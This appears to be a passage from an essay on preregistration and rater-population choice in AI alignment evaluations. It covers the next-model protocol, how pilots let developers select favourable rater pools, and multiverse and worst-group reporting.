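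The two-part form would suit rater pools. A company could record its claim and target population before any pilot. After the pilot, but before the main panel answers, it could record its platform, quotas and threshold.

Vaccaro's proposal, a position paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, concerns behavioural experiments that use language models in place of human participants. It lists 31 researcher degrees of freedom in seven categories, including the model version, the wording of the prompt and the treatment of refusals, but omits the choice of the human group with which researchers compare the models. To show how much the listed choices matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. The test covered 2,430 setups, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting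 the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. In some setups the models showed the reverse of the human effect, and in others they showed a stronger effect than people usually do. Vaccaro took the human range, an index of 0.3 to 0.6, from published psychology studies. If another population had a different range, different setups would count as "human-like", so the choice of human group belongs on the list too.

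Vaccaro cites Horton and other economists, who argued in 2023 that preregistering such an experiment brings little benefit when it costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cost used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, and that registration has to replace this limit now that reruns are nearly free. This is a good argument that cheap experiments need some check, but it doesn't show that registration provides one, because a researcher can do all the reruns before registering. Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilots. Vaccaro admits that researchers can lie about this, though a dated public statement makes lying riskier.

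Two broader guides recommend preregistration but leave room for teams to choose their raters afterwards. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for all kinds of AI evaluation and observes that the largest developers give very little information about why they selected particular human evaluations. Step 2.1 of the team's online outline, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, advises evaluators who use human judgments to consider crowdsourcing platforms. Evaluators register in step 3.2 but determine the annotation setup and run pilots only in step 4.1. They must document any changes, but a team following this order could register before deciding who its raters would be.

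Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union wrote the other guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). Its glossary describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations. The guide covers only automatically graded tests and excludes tests of how models are inclined to behave, so it would not apply to many alignment scores. The Network tells evaluators to check automatic grades against human judgments "on a representative sample". This seems to mean a sample of a model's answers, and the Network does not specify whose judgments to use.

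The Network also tells evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and compute the final score on another. The same rule would work for human raters. A team could choose its exclusion rule and threshold with one group of raters and compute the published score with a new group from the same population.

### Registering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, note that preregistration works in ordinary experiments because the data don't exist when researchers register. With a released language model, researchers can run it as often as they like before registering. Their protocol therefore uses a model that has not yet been released.

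1. The researcher develops the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. The researcher registers all of these, together with a rule for which future models qualify. The rule might name certain model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. It must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies.
3. The researcher waits for the first qualifying release.
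4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result. If the model gives too many invalid answers, by a limit set in the registration, the researcher moves on to the next release.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so all of them are assumed to be human-written. In the second, models read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs.

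The team imagined a dishonest researcher who wants to find many AI reviews, or to show that people ate less on the later day. It tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time. The measure of success is

mitigation rate = hacks that fail on the next model / all hacks for which there is a next model

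The protocol would have stopped 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%). It would still have stopped at least 60% when the imaginary researcher picked the most promising combination instead of a random one. With models from a single company, it would have stopped at least 50%, though this estimate comes from few cases.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model.

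The diary result may be mostly noise. The team's published table has 184 usable combinations of a model and a setup for this task, and 44 of them (24%) crossed the 53% line. Of those 44 hacks, 12 (27%) carried over to the next model, so a setup that had produced a hack on one model was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level at which a standard test would find a significant effect. On the reviews, 23 of 197 combinations (12%) crossed the line and 6 of the 23 hacks (26%) carried over, so some setups pushed different models in the same direction. The protocol is good at removing lucky results, but these data are weaker evidence of how well it removes a lasting bias.

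The difference matters for populations, because a favourable population is usually a lasting bias. Suppose a researcher scores a current model with K populations, registers the one with the highest score, and waits for the next model. If the populations' scores for the two models have a correlation of r and the same spread, then

expected gain on the next model = r × (gain on the current model)

With ten independent populations, the gain on the current model averages 1.54 standard deviations. None of this gain carries over to the next model if r is 0, but about 1.39 standard deviations do if r is 0.9. Wightman and colleagues found that groups deviate from the average in similar ways across ten models, so r is probably high for European countries. Someone who registered Sweden for the next model would probably get another favourable score.

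The protocol also changes which chatbot the claim is about. It tests a company's next chatbot, which provides little evidence about whether the current one is "aligned".

### What a registration of raters would have to fix

Thomas and colleagues want an outsider to be able to decide whether a model qualifies. A registration of raters should likewise let an outsider decide whether a person qualifies. The next table gives an invented example for the claim "our chatbot shares the values of adults in Japan".

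| Decision | Too vague | Precise enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | "Our users" | People aged 18 or over who live in Japan |
| Sampling frame | "The general public" | Everyone on a named company's Japanese survey panel on 1 March |
| Platform | "Online" | That company's website, in Japanese, from 2 to 21 March |
| Quotas | "A diverse sample" | 1,200 people, matching the census on age, gender and region |
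| Exclusions | "Careless responses" | Anyone who fails two of four attention checks, and nobody else |
| Weights | "Where appropriate" | Weights that match the census on education, with no person counting more than five times |
| Aggregation | "Average agreement" | Score the chatbot against each person, then average over people |
| Agreement ceiling | No entry | Average score of each person against every other person |
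| Primary score and threshold | "Strong alignment" | "Aligned" if the 95% interval for the chatbot's score lies entirely above the agreement ceiling |

A company might reasonably choose a stricter or looser threshold than the one in the last row, as long as it can't change its choice later. If it registers a threshold but no method for the ceiling, it can still call a score of 0.76 disappointing or excellent by changing the ceiling it compares the score with.

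The sampling frame in the example also differs from the target population. People on a Japanese survey panel have internet access and have signed up to answer questions, and quotas for age, gender and region don't change that. A careful company would either find a better frame or narrow its claim.

The registration would also have to fix the questions, the model version and the prompts, which the templates by Vaccaro and by Thomas and colleagues already cover. Other choices arise only when the study involves people. The company needs a rule for what happens if it can't fill a quota, since recruiting older people on a second platform to fill it would change the pool. The company should also list every population against which it has already scored this model or an earlier one.

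### What a registration cannot stop

An alignment score is calculated from a model's answers and people's answers. Preregistration restrains a team only if at least one of these sets of answers is still unknown and hard to guess. The table compares three possible remedies against four problems. The remedies are testing a future model, registering with an outside body, and having an independent organisation recruit the raters.

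| Problem | Future model | Outside registry | Independent rater panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can compute the scores before registering | Removes luck but not lasting bias | No help | Helps if the panel's answers are new |
| A developer runs private pilots | No help, since the developer has the model early | Helps only if it can audit | Helps if the developer can't test the panel first |
| Unfavourable studies stay unpublished | No help | Helps if it requires results | Helps if the panel publishes them |
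| The registered pool is biased | No help | Makes the bias visible | Helps only if the panel represents the target population |

With public survey data, a team can score its model against 30 countries, register the one with the best score and then run the "confirmatory" test. The time stamp would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the team chose the country before seeing the scores. Vaccaro points out that researchers who review published studies face a similar problem and still register their plans. Registration limits which studies they can drop later, but it can't show that they hadn't already read the studies. Waiting for a new survey round would help only a little, because a country's values rarely change much in a few years and the old round predicts the new one.

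Private pilots give developers the same foresight about new raters. Suppose a chatbot would score 0.80 with the workers on one platform and 0.74 with those on another, and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. A pilot with 50 people from each platform gives a difference with a standard error of

0.15 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.03

The true difference between the platforms is twice the standard error of the pilot's estimate, so the pilot identifies the more favourable platform about 98% of the time. The pilot uses 100 people and costs $300, at $3 per person. The developer can then preregister the favourable platform, recruit 1,000 new people there, and report a fully preregistered result.

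Testing a future model doesn't prevent a developer from choosing a favourable population, because the developer has access to its next model before the public does. The next-model protocol therefore mainly restrains researchers outside the company. A developer that knows the registered population in advance can also adjust a model to please it, as Meta did for visitors to Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4. To prevent both problems, the developer would have to finalise its model before an independent organisation selects the raters.

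Whether studies can stay hidden depends partly on registry rules. Hofman and colleagues note that researchers can keep a plan private until they are ready to release it. Thomas and colleagues answer this kind of concern by saying that OSF makes plans public after an embargo and that AsPredicted blocks nearly identical plans. If all plans are public, readers can count them. They could then ask why a company registered ten panels and published one result, but they would not know the other nine scores unless the registry also required results.

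Readers can seldom find the missing scores elsewhere. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 100,000 published results for AI models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. The cards make it easier to see who reported what, but the paper leaves the recording of commitments made before a test to separate registries.

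A biased pool is the hardest case for preregistration, because a team can register it honestly. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can preregister a test on unrepresentative data. A blog post on their proposal, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, adds that registering offers "no guarantees of greater construct validity", meaning that the test may still fail to measure what it claims to. If a company registers 600 American crowdworkers for a claim about humanity, following the plan won't make the claim true, though registration does let readers object before the result comes out. An independent panel isn't automatically better, because it may not resemble the target population either. Prolific, for example, is independent of most AI companies, but its workers chose to sign up.

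Preregistration can therefore stop a team from switching to a more favourable population after the results are in. But a team that chooses its own population and has a good way to predict the scores can still pick a favourable one beforehand.

### Reporting every reasonable population

A team can avoid choosing a single population by reporting scores for several. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposed that researchers run their analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and publish all the results. For an alignment score, those choices would include the rater pool, exclusion rules, weights and aggregation method.

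In the following invented example, a company has tested two chatbots with four groups of users and calls a chatbot "aligned" at 0.75.

| Group | Share of users | People tested | Chatbot M | Chatbot N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| B | 30% | 600 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| C | 15% | 300 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| D | 5% | 40 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The company could summarise these scores in several ways.

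| What the company reports | Chatbot M | Chatbot N |
|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Groups weighted by share of users | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Groups weighted equally | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Lowest score in any group | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| All six populations (four groups and two mixtures) | Passes with 3 | Passes with 5 |

A multiverse analysis would show that the verdict on M depends heavily on the population, while the verdict on N hardly does. Six populations, three exclusion rules and two methods of aggregation would give 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 scores for each chatbot. To make so many results easier to read, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) proposed a *Specification Curve Analysis*, a chart that orders all the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. M's curve would rise from 0.58 to 0.86 and N's only from 0.74 to 0.79. The marks would show that M's low scores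 come from groups C and D. Vaccaro used the same kind of chart for the 2,430 anchoring results.

A worst-group score is a chatbot's lowest score with any group. It prevents a high score with a large group from hiding a low one with a small group. M looks slightly better than N when the company weights groups by their share of users, but it does far worse with group D. The International Network suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and they make sense here if a mismatch with group D could cause serious harm.

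Reweighting answers a more practical question: how would the chatbot do with a different mix of people? If the groups have shares w that add up to 1, M's lead over N is

lead = 0.07 × w(A) − 0.06 × w(C) − 0.16 × w(D)

Group B adds nothing to the difference between the two chatbots' scores because they tie there. With the company's own users as the reference population, M leads by about 0.02. A hospital whose patients come half from group C and half from group D would expect 0.64 from M and 0.75 from N, and should buy N. The hospital can work this out only if the company publishes the score for each group.

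Reweighting has a statistical price. Suppose a sample of 100 people includes only 5 from a group that makes up 25% of the target population. Each of the 5 then gets a weight of 5, and each of the other 95 a weight of about 0.79. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 100² / 184 ≈ 54

The 100 people give roughly the same precision as 54 people would. A quarter of the score also depends on five people, who may not be typical of their group.

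### Small groups, cost and the list of populations

Small groups cause even more trouble for worst-group scores. If the standard deviation between people is 0.15, the score of a group of 40 has a standard error of about 0.024. N's score of 0.74 in group D is therefore compatible with a true score anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.79, and its failure there could easily be chance. The problem grows with the number of groups. Suppose a chatbot's true score is 0.78 in each of 20 groups of 40 people. The lowest measured score will on average be 1.87 standard errors below that, or about 0.74, so the chatbot will seem to fail in at least one group even though its true score is high enough to pass in all of them. A company that picks the best of several pools benefits from the same effect in the opposite direction. A team could set a minimum group size in advance, or count a failure only when the whole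 confidence interval lies below the threshold.

Worst-group scores can also reward evasive answers. If one group's mean answer to a question is 0 and another's is 1, a chatbot that answers 0.5 gets the highest possible worst-group score, 0.5, although its answer may represent nobody. The score also counts every disagreement as a failure, even one that a company has good reason to accept, such as the disagreement with many respondents in Tajikistan over wife-beating. If the company reports a score for each group instead of only the lowest, readers can see such a disagreement and the company can explain it.

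Cost depends on where the human answers come from. With public survey data, adding a country costs almost nothing. With new raters, a team needs about 96 people per group to estimate a score to within 0.03, if individual scores again have a standard deviation of 0.15. Twenty groups would require about 1,920 people, or nearly $6,000 at $3 each, which is negligible for a large developer but significant for a graduate student. Even with enough money, a team can't always recruit the people it needs, as Kirk and colleagues found when they recruited in Africa for PRISM.

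Thomas and colleagues object more fundamentally to checks of this kind because researchers can choose to report only the variations that agree. Stability across a hand-picked set doesn't limit the error across the others. For example, a company could report that its chatbot scores above 0.75 in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Canada, and announce that the result holds "across five countries on two continents". Vaccaro warns that reporting only the models that show the expected effect creates the same illusion of stability.

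Vaccaro proposes preregistering the multiverse itself. The researcher lists all the variations and the method for combining them in advance, then reports every result. For populations, a rule would be safer than a list. A company could commit to every country in the latest round of the World Values Survey with at least 1,000 respondents, or every country that supplies at least 1% of its users. It might already know the scores for all of these countries, but it would have much less room to select, because a rule that left out Ethiopia would also leave out other countries. It could still try several rules and keep the one with the best average, so an outside body would ideally set the rule.

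Which populations are reasonable depends on the claim. If a company says that its chatbot shares "human values", it has no good reason to leave out any country with adequate data, and it should name the countries that lack such data. If it says that the chatbot shares the values of adults in Japan, scores from Sweden are irrelevant, and the reasonable alternatives are other ways to sample adults in Japan, such as a postal survey that reaches people who would never join an online panel.
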